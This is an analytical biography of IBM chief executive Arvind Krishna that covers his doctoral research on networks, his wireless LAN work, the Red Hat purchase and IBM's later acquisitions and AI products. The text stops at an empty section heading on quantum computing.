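# Arvind Krishna's career, from IIT Kanpur and Illinois to chief executive of IBM

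## Education and early research on networks

Arvind Krishna (born 1962) is an electrical engineer and the chairman, president and chief executive of IBM, the American computer company (Millward, 2026, *IBM CEO Krishna*). IBM began in 1911 as a maker of punchcard machines and grew rich on mainframes, the large central computers that big organisations run. It has stopped making consumer products and now sells to other businesses (TIME, 2025). Its research arm, IBM Research, is based at the Thomas J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York State. When Krishna became its director in 2015, it had about 3,000 scientists and technologists in 12 laboratories on six continents, according to the Grainger College of Engineering's *Arvind Krishna*. He had started out at IBM Research as a researcher, and The Sunday Times (2023) called him the first IBM chief executive to come from research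 and development.

### Degrees at Kanpur and Illinois

Krishna earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur in 1985. That autumn he enrolled at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign as a graduate student and research assistant, according to Monahan (2020), in *Illinois ECE alumnus Arvind Krishna announced as next CEO of IBM*. In his first semester he took digital communications from Bruce Hajek, who later supervised his doctorate. Hajek remembered a student who "consistently finished in the top one or two in his classes". Hajek headed the department by then and was speaking just after IBM had announced its new chief executive, so some warmth is to be expected. In *Illinois ECE alumnus and IBM CEO Krishna offers memories, advice to students*, Belser (2020) reports that Krishna told Illinois students that digital communications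 and random processes were the courses that influenced him most. Nearly all of his early papers combine the two subjects.

His master's thesis, finished in 1987 under Dilip Sarwate, was on error-correcting codes, which add extra symbols to a message so that the receiver can correct errors introduced in transmission. An (n, k) code turns k symbols of data into a block of n symbols. The more places in which any two valid blocks differ, the more errors the receiver can correct, but the closest pair of valid blocks can differ in at most n − k + 1 places. Codes that reach this limit are called maximum-distance-separable, and they provide the most protection possible for their number of extra symbols.

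Krishna and Sarwate (1990), in *Pseudocyclic maximum-distance-separable codes*, asked when a code can reach that ceiling and also have a convenient regularity. In a pseudocyclic code, one can shift a valid block along by one place, multiply the symbol that falls off the end by a fixed number a, put it back at the front, and get another valid block. The symbols come from a finite number system with q elements, and whether suitable codes exist depends on how n, k, a and q fit together:

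- If n divides q − 1, everything hangs on the order of a, meaning how many copies of a one must multiply together to get 1. Suitable codes exist exactly when that order divides (q − 1)/n, and then they exist for every k. When the condition fails, every pseudocyclic code of length n is just a shorter one interleaved.
- If n divides q + 1 and is odd, suitable codes exist for every k.
- If n divides q + 1 and is even, nontrivial codes exist only for odd k when a is a perfect square in the number system, and only for even k when it is not.

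For example, in arithmetic modulo 7 with blocks of three symbols, of the multipliers 1 to 6, only 1 and 6 work. The paper shows where to look for good codes. It is pure algebra, very different from the work on networks that Krishna turned to next.

Hajek became Krishna's adviser in August 1987. Sources disagree on the year of the doctorate. The formal record, the library's entry for the thesis, gives 1991, as do Monahan, the Grainger College of Engineering and the Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering's *Arvind Krishna*. Belser gives 1990, as does Hajek's own list of former students, Illinois ECE's *Current Students*. Krishna joined IBM in 1990, and press accounts, such as Fortune (2020), usually say he did so after getting the PhD. He probably finished the research in 1990, left for IBM and formally received the degree in 1991, though this is an inference.

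### The thesis

Krishna's thesis, *Communication with few buffers* (1991), is about networks with little memory for holding packets, the small blocks in which data travels. When two packets need the same link at once, one normally waits in a buffer, which is memory inside the switch. Buffers must keep up with the speed of the link, so they are harder to provide in faster networks. Monahan says the thesis was intended for the switching fabric inside high-speed routers.

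Deflection routing eliminates the waiting. The node gives the contested link to one packet and sends the other out on a free link, even though it leads the wrong way. The misrouted packet then continues from wherever it ends up. Greenberg and Hajek (1992), in *Deflection Routing in Hypercube Networks*, trace the idea to the "hot potato" routing in Baran's 1964 paper. Krishna studied which packet should get the contested link.

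He studied this on the shuffle-exchange network, where the answer matters a good deal. Liew (1997) describes the network in *On the Stability of Shuffle-Exchange and Bidirectional Shuffle-Exchange Deflection Networks*. Every node has a binary label and two outgoing links, numbered 0 and 1. Each link leads to the node whose label is formed by dropping the first digit of the current node's label and adding the link's number at the end. A packet therefore reaches its destination by following the links that match the digits of the destination's label, in order. With 8 nodes, the labels have three digits and the trip takes up to three hops.

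The following example is an illustration, not one from the thesis. Packet A is at node 110, one hop over link 1 from its destination, node 101. Packet B starts at the same node and is bound for 111. Its three-hop route, 110, 101, 011, 111, also begins with link 1.

If the node deflects A, A goes out on link 0 to 100. The shortest route from there to 101 is 100, 001, 010, 101, which takes three more hops, so A needs four hops in all instead of one. If the node deflects B instead, B also lands at 100 with three hops left, so it needs four in all instead of three. Assuming no further collisions, the two packets together take five hops if A gets the link and seven if B does.

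Krishna showed that giving priority to the packet closest to its destination is the best rule "in a certain sense", because a deflection sends a packet back to the beginning and the closest packet has the most progress to lose. He showed this using approximate equations that predict how the packets in the network spread over the possible states. He also used the equations, for two different priority rules, to bound how long a loaded network probably takes to empty and to relate delay to throughput. The choice of rule greatly affected performance.

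The rule hardly matters in other networks. Greenberg and Hajek studied the hypercube, where a deflection moves a packet only one hop farther from its destination. They let each node handle its packets in random order and concluded that it would be hard to do significantly better.

Krishna and Hajek (1990) analyzed the priority rule in *Performance of Shuffle-Like Switching Networks with Deflection*. Liew credits Lawrie and Padua with suggesting the rule in 1980 and cites Krishna and Hajek among the later work on it. Liew also found that if nodes settle conflicts at random, a large shuffle network can become unstable. Past a certain load, deflections add traffic, which causes more deflections, and the network delivers fewer packets as it fills. Giving priority to the packet nearest its destination removes that instability, at least under the model's assumption of evenly spread traffic. Researchers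 were still designing deflection routers two decades after Krishna's thesis. Fallin, Craik and Mutlu (2011), in *CHIPPER*, designed them for the networks inside multi-core chips, where there is again reason to avoid buffers.

The second part of the thesis turns from packet-switched to circuit-switched networks, such as the old telephone system, in which a call reserves capacity on every link of its route before it starts. If any link is full, the network rejects the call. There is an exact formula for how often this happens, but nobody knew how to compute it for a large network, so engineers used a shortcut called the reduced-load approximation. It treats each link as independent of the others and reduces the traffic reaching a link to allow for calls already rejected elsewhere.

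How wrong can the shortcut be? Hajek and Krishna, in *Bounds on the Accuracy of the Reduced-Load Blocking Formula*, answered this for a deliberately simple case in which every route has two links and every link carries one call. Let ρ be the highest rate at which calls arrive for any single route, counted per average call length. They proved that

1/(1 + ρ) ≤ P(both links free) / [P(first free) × P(second free)] ≤ 1 + ρ

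for any pair of links. If the links really were independent, the ratio in the middle would be exactly 1, so a small ρ means they are nearly independent. It follows that the highest blocking probability in the network is within a factor of e^ρ of the estimate. With ρ at 0.01 and an estimate of 20%, for instance, the true figure lies between about 19.8% and 20.2%.

Intuitively, if many routes cross each link but little traffic passes through any particular pair of links, then knowing that one link is busy gives little information about another. The main advance was removing the requirement, in earlier results of this kind, that networks be highly symmetric. However, the restriction to two-link routes and single-call links is severe. Hajek and Krishna hoped that others could extend the method.

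The last part of the thesis returns to packet routing, on a butterfly network with small buffers. A butterfly arranges its nodes in levels. At each level, a packet takes a "straight" link if one digit of its current row already matches the destination and a "cross" link otherwise, as *Simple algorithms for routing on butterfly networks with bounded queues* explains. Krishna's butterfly has N = n × 2ⁿ nodes, so n = 10 gives 10,240. A packet may have to cross all n levels, and n grows in proportion to log N, so in general no routing method can be faster than a time proportional to log N. Small buffers can make routing take far longer, because they can fill up and block the nodes behind them.

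Krishna presented an algorithm that routes packets in O(log N) time, meaning at most a small constant multiple of log N. He based it on Ranade's method for making many processors behave as though they shared one memory. For t above a threshold of order log N, the probability that routing takes more than t steps is less than c × αᵗ, where c and α are constants and α is less than 1. This bound holds when every node sends one packet to a different destination. It also holds for less regular traffic, provided that no group of n nodes, in a fixed division of the network, has to send or receive more than a constant multiple of n packets.

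Hajek recalled Krishna "taking the lead" on the butterfly project, with a fellow graduate student. *Sharper analysis of packet routing on a butterfly* (Krishna, Hajek and Pietracaprina, 1994), the published version, followed a 1991 conference paper. All of this work was theoretical, including the thesis, which offers approximations, proofs and an algorithm. Krishna's research came closer to commercial products at IBM.

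### Wireless research at IBM

Krishna's first job, in 1990, was at the Watson Research Center, where he worked on computer systems and networks. "It blew me away," he told The Sunday Times of the work there. The newspaper put IBM's revenues that year at $69 billion and its share of the world computing market at nearly 60%. IBM lost almost $16 billion over the next three years.

By the mid-1990s he was working on wireless local area networks (LANs), the forerunners of Wi-Fi. Part of this work was still probability theory. A 1997 paper he wrote with Hajek and IBM's Richard LaMaire, listed in Illinois ECE's *Selected Papers*, is about "capture", when a receiver picks out one of several simultaneous transmissions. The more practical work dealt with a fault in how base stations handled their queues.

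Unlike errors on cables, errors on radio links come in bursts, for example when somebody walks behind a pillar, and for a while almost nothing gets through. In *Enhancing throughput over wireless LANs using channel state dependent packet scheduling* (1996), Krishna and three co-authors, including Bhagwat and Bhattacharya, pointed out that most wireless LANs made matters worse by resending lost packets. During a burst the repeats mostly fail too, and they use up airtime. If the station also sends packets strictly in order of arrival, one packet for an unreachable laptop holds up the packets behind it, including those for laptops with good reception.

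They proposed a scheduler that considers the state of each radio link when choosing the next packet. In the pillar case, it would set aside the packets for the hidden laptop, send the others, and come back when the link had recovered. They compared several versions and reported significantly better use of the channel in typical wireless LAN set-ups. The scheduler sits in the device driver, the software that operates the radio card, so a manufacturer could probably add it without redesigning the radio. The paper reflects the years Krishna had already spent studying which packet should go first. It has 276 citations in the Scopus database, a solid number for a networking conference paper.

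Some of the wireless research reached products. IIT Kanpur's *Dr. Arvind Krishna* lists two IBM Outstanding Technical Achievement Awards, for the "Entry Level Wireless LAN Product Family" and for a system called SAMBA Wireless LAN, as well as an IBM Research award for RFID, the radio tags that identify goods. IBM gives these awards to its own staff, so they are decent evidence that Krishna contributed to the products but weak evidence of how the products compared with those of other companies. The Grainger College of Engineering says he is a co-author of 15 patents and has edited journals for the IEEE and the ACM, the main professional societies in electrical engineering and computing.

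IBM's *Arvind Krishna*, the company's official biography, goes further, crediting him with having "helped create the world's first commercial wireless system". This cannot be literally true, since companies were selling radio communication many decades before 1990. Even if IBM means the first commercial wireless LAN, the claim does not fit the dates.

The American wireless LAN business grew out of a 1985 decision by the Federal Communications Commission, the US radio regulator, to open three frequency bands to unlicensed spread-spectrum radios, which spread their signal over a wide range of frequencies. In *Wireless LANs and Mobile Networking*, a survey from August 1996, LaMaire, Krishna and colleagues credited the rule change with encouraging the technology. In 1986 a Canadian company, Telesystems SLW, began developing a system for barcode scanning and stock control, meant to replace an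 older kind of radio link from companies such as Telxon. By 1988, when Krishna was a doctoral student in Illinois, Telesystems had the first US authorisation for a spread-spectrum radio in the 900 MHz band, according to Cisco's corporate history.

The other strong candidate is WaveLAN, from the computer maker NCR. ETHW's *Milestones:WaveLAN, Precursor of Wi-Fi, 1987* dates the work to 1987 and says that it reached nearly ten times the data rate of existing wireless links. According to ePanorama, NCR launched the product at a networking event in Dallas in 1990, the year Krishna joined IBM. Accounts of WaveLAN's dates vary, and it is debatable which of these products, none of them IBM's, was the first true LAN.

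The biography may refer to some narrower first, but it gives neither a product nor a year, so the claim can't be checked. The awards and the 1996 papers support a smaller claim, that Krishna helped develop early wireless LAN products at IBM, in a market that other companies had opened.

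## Running IBM divisions and buying Red Hat

### Management posts

Krishna moved from research to IBM's business side in the late 1990s. In Thoma Bravo's *Orlando Bravo and IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI* (2026), an interview in front of the private equity firm's investors, he said he left research after six to eight years, so in about 1997 or 1998. He also held several management posts before 2009, although short biographies often say he stayed in research until then. Goldman (2025) writes in *Inside IBM's rebound* that he spent 23 years at IBM Research, "off and on", five of them as its head. That also looks too long, since eight years as a researcher and five as director make only 13.

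His first business post was in cybersecurity. A mentor, whom Krishna did not name, gave him the job even though he had never run a business. IBM had no strategy for the field, and the mentor offered some money for acquisitions. Krishna bought two companies, Dascom and Access360. He sold IBM's public-key infrastructure business, which dealt in the digital certificates computers use to identify one another, to Verisign.

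IBM's official biography says he "founded IBM's security software business". IBM apparently had at least one security business before he arrived, since he sold it, so "assembled" may be more accurate than "founded". The Next Platform, a trade publication on large computer systems, has the fullest account of these years from outside IBM. It says he created the business through acquisitions and internal development, and that this is how he "broke out of the pack".

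Accounts of Krishna's next posts come mostly from official biographies, chiefly the one from the Grainger College of Engineering, and IBM probably supplied much of the wording. As vice president for database servers, he oversaw development of a product line with sales in the billions. As vice president of strategy for IBM Software, he identified more than 10 companies to buy and led their integration into IBM, which was good practice for buying Red Hat. He told Thoma Bravo that he had protested that he was a technologist with no business background, but that the strategy job taught him to take a long view and put "some math" behind large trends.

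From 2009 to 2012, Krishna was general manager of Information Management, which sold databases and software for combining and analyzing data. Revenue grew by roughly 50%, or about 14% a year if that took three years. The biography attributes the growth to both new products and acquisitions, but doesn't give the share from each. Any division can add revenue by buying companies, so the figure is weak evidence of how well he ran the existing business.

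In 2013 IBM put Krishna in charge of developing and manufacturing its hardware. "I'm a software guy," he recalled thinking. His organization developed the POWER8 processor for IBM's servers. The biography calls it the first processor designed for "Big Data", a claim that is hard to test because "Big Data" is a marketing category. His organization also introduced OpenPOWER, which opened IBM's processor technology to other companies, and brought a new chip-making process to market, though IBM later stopped making its own chips.

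Krishna became director of IBM Research in January 2015, the 11th person to hold the post in seven decades. Jay Gambetta, who leads IBM's work on quantum computers, told Goldman that the early team needed "space and protection to do crazy things" and that Krishna provided both. Gambetta was speaking about his own chief executive, but his account is better evidence than most of the biographies offer because it describes a particular decision.

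By July 2017 Krishna was running IBM's cloud business. In October 2018 his title was senior vice president for hybrid cloud, and by May 2019 he led Cloud and Cognitive Software, the division for cloud, data and AI software. If he headed research for five years, as Goldman says, the research and cloud jobs must have overlapped. By 2020, according to The Next Platform, he had run nearly every part of IBM except the core systems group, the services business and the financing arm. IBM often moves possible future chief executives through different parts of the company.

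### The case for hybrid cloud

Cloud computing means renting computing power and storage over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the business. IBM had bought SoftLayer for a couple of billion dollars to compete with them, but it was far behind. By mid-2017, its total revenue had also shrunk for 19 quarters in a row, according to a Bloomberg profile that TechCentral ran in February 2020.

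IBM's own figures looked much better. IBM (2019) put its cloud revenue at more than $19 billion over 12 months, a quarter of the company's total. But the cloud figure included software, services and hardware that helped customers use clouds, as well as the computing IBM rented out. Fortune (2018) quoted Ben Thompson, the analyst behind the newsletter Stratechery, calling IBM's earlier commitment to the cloud "an accounting fiction".

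Krishna seems to have shared the low opinion of IBM's cloud. He told Thoma Bravo that IBM could have spent $10 billion a year on it for five years and still been five years behind, in fourth or fifth place at best. He wanted IBM to sell something that customers would need whichever cloud they used, so that IBM would gain from its rivals' growth.

The case for buying Red Hat depended on Krishna's forecast that companies would keep about half of their computing out of public clouds, which are open to any paying customer. He said the argument worked equally well at 40% or 60%. As Krishna remembers it, the conventional wisdom in 2016 and 2017 was that companies would move everything to one public cloud. But large companies would not want to be locked in to a single supplier, and customers outside the United States had a further reason for caution, because somebody could cut the undersea cables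 they depended on.

If Krishna was right, a typical large company would keep some applications in its own data centres, put others in several rented clouds, and want to run them all as one system, known as a hybrid cloud. In SiliconANGLE's *Red Hat purchase backs up IBM’s big prediction on the hybrid future* (2019), he said a large company typically runs 3,000 to 15,000 applications. With that many, rewriting each one for every place it might run would be impractical.

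Containers offer a way around this. A program usually relies on other software on its machine, often in particular versions, and may fail on a machine that lacks them. A container packages the program with the software it needs, so it works unchanged elsewhere. Containers on one machine share its operating system, which makes them lighter than virtual machines, an older method that gives each program a simulated computer with its own operating system.

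The shared operating system is usually Linux, which is open source, so anyone may read, change and reuse its code. Red Hat made its money by selling subscriptions to a tested and supported version. It also sold OpenShift, a platform for building and running containers. OpenShift uses Kubernetes, an open-source program that spreads containers across many machines and restarts the ones that fail. A bank could build a payments program on OpenShift, run it in its own data centre, and later move it to Amazon's cloud with little or no rewriting.

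Krishna insisted on open software because he thought customers would be afraid of a proprietary platform. For that reason he passed over a larger company that he did not name, probably VMware, the leading maker of virtual-machine software. Red Hat's Linux business would provide credibility, but Krishna was betting mainly on its OpenShift software. He thought OpenShift, with sales of only about $110 million a year, could grow as large as the Linux business.

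### Persuading IBM and winning the bidding

In July 2017 Krishna demonstrated an unfinished hybrid cloud product from his laptop to 60 or 70 senior IBM leaders, including Ginni Rometty, then chief executive. "I think the light bulb went off for everybody," he told Bloomberg. IBM launched the product three months later.

Persuading everyone that IBM should buy Red Hat was harder and took a year. Krishna says he was convinced by early 2017 but first arranged a closer partnership, so that IBM could judge Red Hat's managers and hear what customers thought of it. Serious internal work on a purchase began about six months later, and IBM approached Red Hat about six months after that.

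Krishna has not named his opponents, but he has said they objected that Linux was a mature product, so its sales would grow about as fast as the server market, at 3 to 6% a year. He answered that Linux was also taking about three points of market share a year from Windows, and that added features could raise its growth to the high single digits. The colleagues who doubted him mostly did not see what OpenShift could become. The executive who is now IBM's chief financial officer came to support the plan, which helped.

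Rometty and the board decided to buy Red Hat, but TechCentral's profile says IBM did so "at Krishna's suggestion", and The Next Platform says he drove the acquisition. Both were writing just after IBM named him its next chief executive, when they had good reason to play up his part, but they agree with his own account, which nobody seems to dispute. Rometty opened the talks over lunch with Red Hat's chief executive, Jim Whitehurst, in April 2018, which fits Krishna's timetable.

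Murray (2018), in *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Says $34 Billion Deal for Red Hat*, asked Rometty what IBM could do as Red Hat's owner that it could not do as its partner. She replied that owning it would speed up customers' move to the cloud, since they had moved only about 20% of their work and the harder 80% remained. This explains why there was a market, but not really why IBM had to own Red Hat to serve it. Competition from other buyers would have been a better reason.

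Three other companies were interested in buying Red Hat, according to its merger proxy statement, which lists them as Parties A, B and C. Unnamed sources told Business Insider that they were Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

- In March 2018 Microsoft expressed interest. It withdrew on October 10, citing doubts about getting regulators' approval in the United States and Europe.
- On September 27 IBM offered $185 a share. Red Hat's board called this "inadequate" and had its advisers draw up a list of other possible buyers.
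- On October 20 Google declined to bid and proposed a partnership and a minority stake instead. Amazon, which Red Hat had approached about a week earlier, also declined.
- On October 28 IBM and Red Hat announced a deal at $190 a share.

IBM raised its offer by $5 a share, a total of roughly $900 million. No rival made a bid, but IBM could not have known in September that none would. Even the rejected offer was 59% above Red Hat's last closing price.

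### Price and payback

IBM completed its purchase of Red Hat on July 9, 2019, paying about $34 billion in cash, part of which it borrowed. The total was ten times Red Hat's yearly revenue of $3.4 billion. The price of $190 a share was 63% more than the closing price of $116.68 given in Bloomberg's *IBM to Acquire Linux Distributor Red Hat for $33.4 Billion*. IBM also planned to suspend share buybacks in 2020 and 2021.

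Red Hat was the largest acquisition IBM had ever made. IBM's official biography of Krishna still calls it "the largest software acquisition", while Goldman more carefully says that it was the largest at the time. Broadcom has since made a larger one, agreeing in 2022 to buy VMware for about $61 billion and completing the purchase in 2023.

Many commentators thought IBM had paid too much and acted too late. One software analyst told Fortune that buying Red Hat "only helps the ice cube melt more slowly". Dennis Gaughan of the research firm Gartner pointed out to Fortune (2018) that Microsoft and Google were pushing similar hybrid strategies. Rometty called the sum "a very fair price", according to Oman Observer's *Red Hat jumps, IBM shares dip on mega-merger deal*.

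Krishna remembers IBM's shares falling 20% on the day of the announcement. CRN's *IBM CEO’s Letter To Investors Spoke To Deeply Held Leadership Principle*, from August 2026, puts the fall at about 5%. He may be conflating two episodes, since at one point in the interview he dates the board's reaction to October 2014. The reaction itself is plausible: directors feared that an activist investor would attack the company and ruled out other large deals for 24 months.

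The Next Platform suggested in early 2020 that IBM could earn back what it paid for Red Hat by 2023 if Red Hat's sales grew 30% a year. It estimated Red Hat's 2019 sales at $3.85 billion. The table below compounds that figure at 30% and at 14%, the growth rate Krishna recalls for the first five years.

| Year | Revenue at 30% growth ($ billion) | Revenue at 14% growth ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.85 | 3.85 |
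| 2020 | 5.01 | 4.39 |
| 2021 | 6.51 | 5.00 |
| 2022 | 8.46 | 5.70 |
| 2023 | 11.00 | 6.50 |
| Total | 34.8 | 25.4 |

The first total, $34.8 billion, matches the price, but it is revenue, out of which Red Hat had to pay its engineers and salespeople. It also includes the first half of 2019, before IBM owned the company. Krishna says Red Hat was producing not quite $1 billion of cash a year on $3.4 billion of revenue. At that ratio, $34.8 billion of revenue would produce about $10 billion of cash, less than a third of the price. With 14% growth, the cash produced by the end of 2023 would be only about $7 billion.

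Red Hat's growth never stayed near 30% for long. It reached 19% in the third quarter of 2019 and 24% in the fourth, according to The Next Platform, and then slowed. In August 2026, CRN put Red Hat's annual run rate, meaning its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at around $8 billion. That is growth of 11 or 12% a year since the last results before the purchase. At 30% a year, Red Hat would have passed $8 billion in 2022.

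But Krishna had promised the board 12% growth, and Red Hat has roughly met that target. His claim that growth sped up under IBM is weaker, because revenue was already growing 15% a year before the purchase closed, according to IBM, and he recalls about 14% a year for the five years after it. Keeping up that pace while doubling in size is still a decent result.

The bet on OpenShift has only partly succeeded. Krishna said in 2025 that its sales had passed $1.5 billion, out of about $7.5 billion for Red Hat, and that sales of Ansible, a tool for automating computer operations, had gone from almost nothing to perhaps $500 million. If his round figures are accurate, OpenShift supplied about a third of Red Hat's growth. More than half came from everything else, mostly Linux, which his colleagues had thought too mature but which grew by 8 or 9% a year, as fast as he had told them it could. OpenShift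 grew enormously but was probably still much smaller than the Linux business.

Krishna's gut feeling is that Red Hat would now be worth about $70 billion on its own, double what IBM paid. That is a little over nine times revenue, close to the multiple critics called too high in 2018. If buyers would still pay that much, the deal has been a clear success. At five times revenue, Red Hat would be worth $37.5 billion, and IBM's gain would have come mainly from the cash it has collected since the purchase.

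### Neutrality and the source code

Red Hat's software ran on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which were partners of Red Hat and competitors of IBM. If those companies came to see Red Hat as an arm of IBM, they would have good reason to promote alternatives, and customers who bought its software to avoid being tied to one supplier might leave. So IBM promised to keep Red Hat neutral. IBM and Red Hat said in their announcement (Red Hat, 2018) that Red Hat would be a distinct unit with its own managers, headquarters, brands and way of developing software, and that it would keep building its partnerships with the other cloud providers.

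Whitehurst told employees that Red Hat had to remain "the neutral, 100% open-source platform that we've always been", as Business North Carolina reported. 451 Research (2019), a technology research firm, surveyed several hundred IT executives soon after the announcement and concluded that they were less sure, putting the odds only slightly in IBM's favour.

Red Hat's results were now part of Krishna's division, so he was partly responsible for keeping the promise. The Next Platform credited him with a "delicate touch" in the first months. The later growth also suggests that customers and rival clouds did not leave Red Hat in large numbers, though it doesn't show how much Red Hat would have sold as an independent company.

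The worst dispute over open source came in 2023. Red Hat had long published the source code of Red Hat Enterprise Linux, its main product, for anyone to download. Projects such as Rocky Linux and AlmaLinux used it to make free, nearly identical versions. That June, Red Hat restricted the exact source code to its customers and others with a Red Hat account, under terms that let it end the subscriptions of customers who republish the code. It still published CentOS Stream, the development version from which the product is made.

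Critics, including the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends open-source licences, said this went against the spirit of the GPL, the licence that covers much of Linux. The GPL requires a distributor to give source code to the people who receive the program, and lets them pass it on. Red Hat meets the first requirement, but the two sides disagree about whether customers are really free to pass the code on if they may lose their subscription for doing so. Red Hat replied that it was meeting its obligations, and that companies that rebuild its code without improving it put the open-source business at risk.

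It is unclear whether IBM had any part in the decision. The 2018 promises were mainly about contributing to open-source projects and supporting their communities, and Red Hat still does both. They did not oblige Red Hat to make its finished product easy to copy. But IBM had also pledged to support the "continued freedom of open source", and people who relied on the free versions could reasonably feel that Red Hat had become less open under its new owner.

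In Semafor's *Arvind Krishna, IBM CEO, on Big Bets, AI, and Quantum* (2026), Krishna said he thinks buying Red Hat got him the job of chief executive.

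## Chief executive and chairman since 2020

### The succession

On January 30, 2020, IBM's board elected Krishna chief executive, effective April 6. Ginni Rometty stayed on as executive chairman until she retired at the end of the year, and Krishna became chairman on January 1, 2021. IBM (2020) counts him as its tenth chief executive.

Krishna took over a shrinking company. IBM's revenue had fallen from $107 billion in 2011, the year before Rometty took charge, to $77 billion in 2019, partly because it had sold businesses. After buying Red Hat, IBM owed about $63 billion. Two weeks after Krishna started, IBM withdrew its forecast for the year because of the pandemic.

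The board did not explain its choice in any detail. The announcement, published in Light Reading's *IBM CEO Rometty Steps Down, Cloud Boss Arvind Krishna Named New Chief* (2020), described Krishna as a principal architect of the Red Hat purchase. According to Edwards (2020), Rometty called him "a brilliant technologist" and credited him with a significant role in IBM's AI, cloud, quantum computing and blockchain work. Krishna has since spent money on all of these fields except blockchain, which never became much of a business for IBM.

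The board also made Jim Whitehurst, the head of Red Hat, president of IBM. Whitehurst had run a public company for 12 years and Krishna had never run one, so the pairing made sense. Whitehurst resigned as president in July 2021, after 15 months, and IBM's shares fell about 5% that day. Krishna now also holds the title of president.

Krishna is the first IBM chief executive to have worked as a researcher and the first to have directed IBM Research. The Sunday Times described him as the first from research and development, which is more accurate than calling him the first technologist, because earlier chief executives also had technical training. Rometty had a degree in computer science and electrical engineering and joined IBM as a systems engineer, though she rose through consulting, sales and strategy. Louis Gerstner, who ran the company from 1993 to 2002, had studied engineering but came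 from consulting and consumer goods.

### Spinning off Kyndryl

Krishna's first big decision, announced in October 2020, was to separate IBM's managed infrastructure services business from the rest of the company. The business had about $19 billion in yearly revenue and ran other companies' data centres, servers and networks under long contracts. Customers who moved to cloud services needed less of this work, and the business was shrinking.

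IBM spun off the unit as a separate company, Kyndryl, and in November 2021 gave IBM's shareholders one Kyndryl share for every five IBM shares they held. IBM kept just under 20% of Kyndryl and later disposed of that stake.

A company can raise its growth rate by getting rid of a large, shrinking business, even if its other businesses grow no faster. Suppose $54 billion of revenue is growing by 4% a year and another $19 billion is shrinking by 5%. Total revenue grows by only 1.7%. Without the shrinking part, the company grows by 4%.

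Much of IBM's improvement comes from its separation from Kyndryl. Without the Kyndryl business, IBM's revenue rose from about $55 billion in 2020 to $67.5 billion in 2025, or about 4% a year. Kyndryl's revenue has meanwhile fallen to about $15 billion. If the two were still one company, revenue would have grown by a little over 2% a year. The 4% figure also slightly overstates IBM's growth, because its sales to Kyndryl have counted as outside revenue only since the separation. In the first quarter of 2022, those sales contributed about 5 of IBM's 11 percentage points of growth at constant exchange rates.

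The spin-off also had a business case. As part of IBM, the services unit had an awkward relationship with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose clouds its customers were moving to. Kyndryl signed partnerships with all three within about four months of leaving IBM. IBM could put its cash and attention into software, which has much higher margins. IBM (2026) reported gross margins of 82.6% in software and 28.9% in consulting for the second quarter of 2026.

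### HashiCorp and Confluent

Krishna used much of the cash to buy software companies. The two largest purchases since Red Hat both extend the hybrid cloud idea. IBM paid roughly ten times yearly revenue for each, about the multiple that critics had thought too high for Red Hat.

IBM agreed to buy HashiCorp in April 2024 for $6.4 billion, net of HashiCorp's cash, and completed the deal in February 2025. HashiCorp's best-known product, Terraform, sets up the servers, networks and databases a program needs. An engineer describes them in a file, and Terraform compares the file with what already exists and makes the changes, on any of the big clouds or in a customer's own data centre. Without such a tool, staff have to set everything up by hand, in a different way for each cloud. Another product, Vault, stores the passwords and keys that programs use to reach one another. According to *IBM’s Enterprise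 AI Bet Is Paying Off* (Kovar, 2026), Krishna said in October 2026 that Vault could also register AI agents, check what they are allowed to do and cut off their access.

HashiCorp's results are hard to judge from outside IBM. In July 2026 IBM's chief financial officer, Jim Kavanaugh, reported record quarterly bookings and faster revenue growth for HashiCorp, but he gave no revenue figure. IBM reports HashiCorp within its Automation line, which grew by only 4% in the second quarter of 2026 and shrank by 3% in the third. Either HashiCorp is still too small to affect that line much or IBM's older automation products are doing badly, and probably both are true.

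IBM completed its $11 billion purchase of Confluent in March 2026. Confluent's software is built on Kafka, an open-source system for moving data as events happen. Programs have to query an ordinary database for information, but Kafka sends each card payment, for example, immediately to every program subscribed to payments, so one can update the balance while another checks for fraud. Krishna justifies the purchase by saying that AI agents need to know the current state of a business and that 90% of company data is not in the cloud. IBM describes Confluent as a way to stream live data to models and agents wherever they run.

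IBM's Data line, which includes Confluent, grew by 19% in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Most of that growth probably came from the acquisition. Confluent was taking in about $300 million a quarter before the purchase, while IBM's total software revenue rose by $374 million in the second quarter from a year earlier. Without Confluent, software would have grown by perhaps 1%. IBM's total revenue rose by only $185 million, so it would almost certainly have fallen without Confluent. Kavanaugh said Confluent was on track after its first full quarter, but it is too early to say whether IBM can make it grow faster than it would have alone.

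### watsonx

IBM had been selling AI under the name Watson since its question-answering system won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The biggest effort, in health care, disappointed, and Krishna sold its data and software in 2022. In May 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT, he introduced watsonx, a set of tools that companies use to build and run AI models, prepare data for them and monitor what the models do. Customers can use IBM's own small models, called Granite, or those of other companies. IBM has since added Orchestrate, for managing AI agents, and Bob, which helps programmers write and modernize software.

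IBM developed most of this itself, so there is no purchase price to compare with the results. For a long time, IBM's preferred measure of success was its "book of business" in generative AI. Krishna put it at more than $3 billion in October 2024, up more than $1 billion in three months (IBM, 2024). By January 2026 it was above $12.5 billion.

That is fast growth, but the figure is a running total of orders since 2023, not revenue, and only part of it relates to watsonx. More than four-fifths of the total is consulting contracts, under which IBM's staff may well be installing other companies' AI. Software orders came to little more than $2 billion over two and a half years, compared with IBM's software revenue of about $30 billion a year.

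The consulting orders have not made the business grow either. In October 2026, Kavanaugh said that AI supplied about 30% of consulting revenue and 35% of the consulting backlog (Wheatley, 2026, *IBM tops expectations as it struggles to bounce back from Q2 mainframe*). Yet total consulting revenue was flat, so other consulting work must have shrunk by about as much as AI work grew. Consulting's gross margin also slipped from 28.9% to 27.4% (Wheatley, 2026). Kavanaugh said this was because IBM had reinvested its savings in software that could do more of the consultants' work.

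Kovar reported mixed results at Clear Technologies, a Dallas company that sells IBM products. Its president, Phil Godwin, was having "quite a bit of success" with Bob among customers with older IBM machines, but added, "We're not doing much with watsonx." Krishna counts Bob as part of watsonx, so the products may be doing better than the brand. This is weak evidence, though, because it comes from a single reseller that mostly handles hardware.

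### Quantum computing

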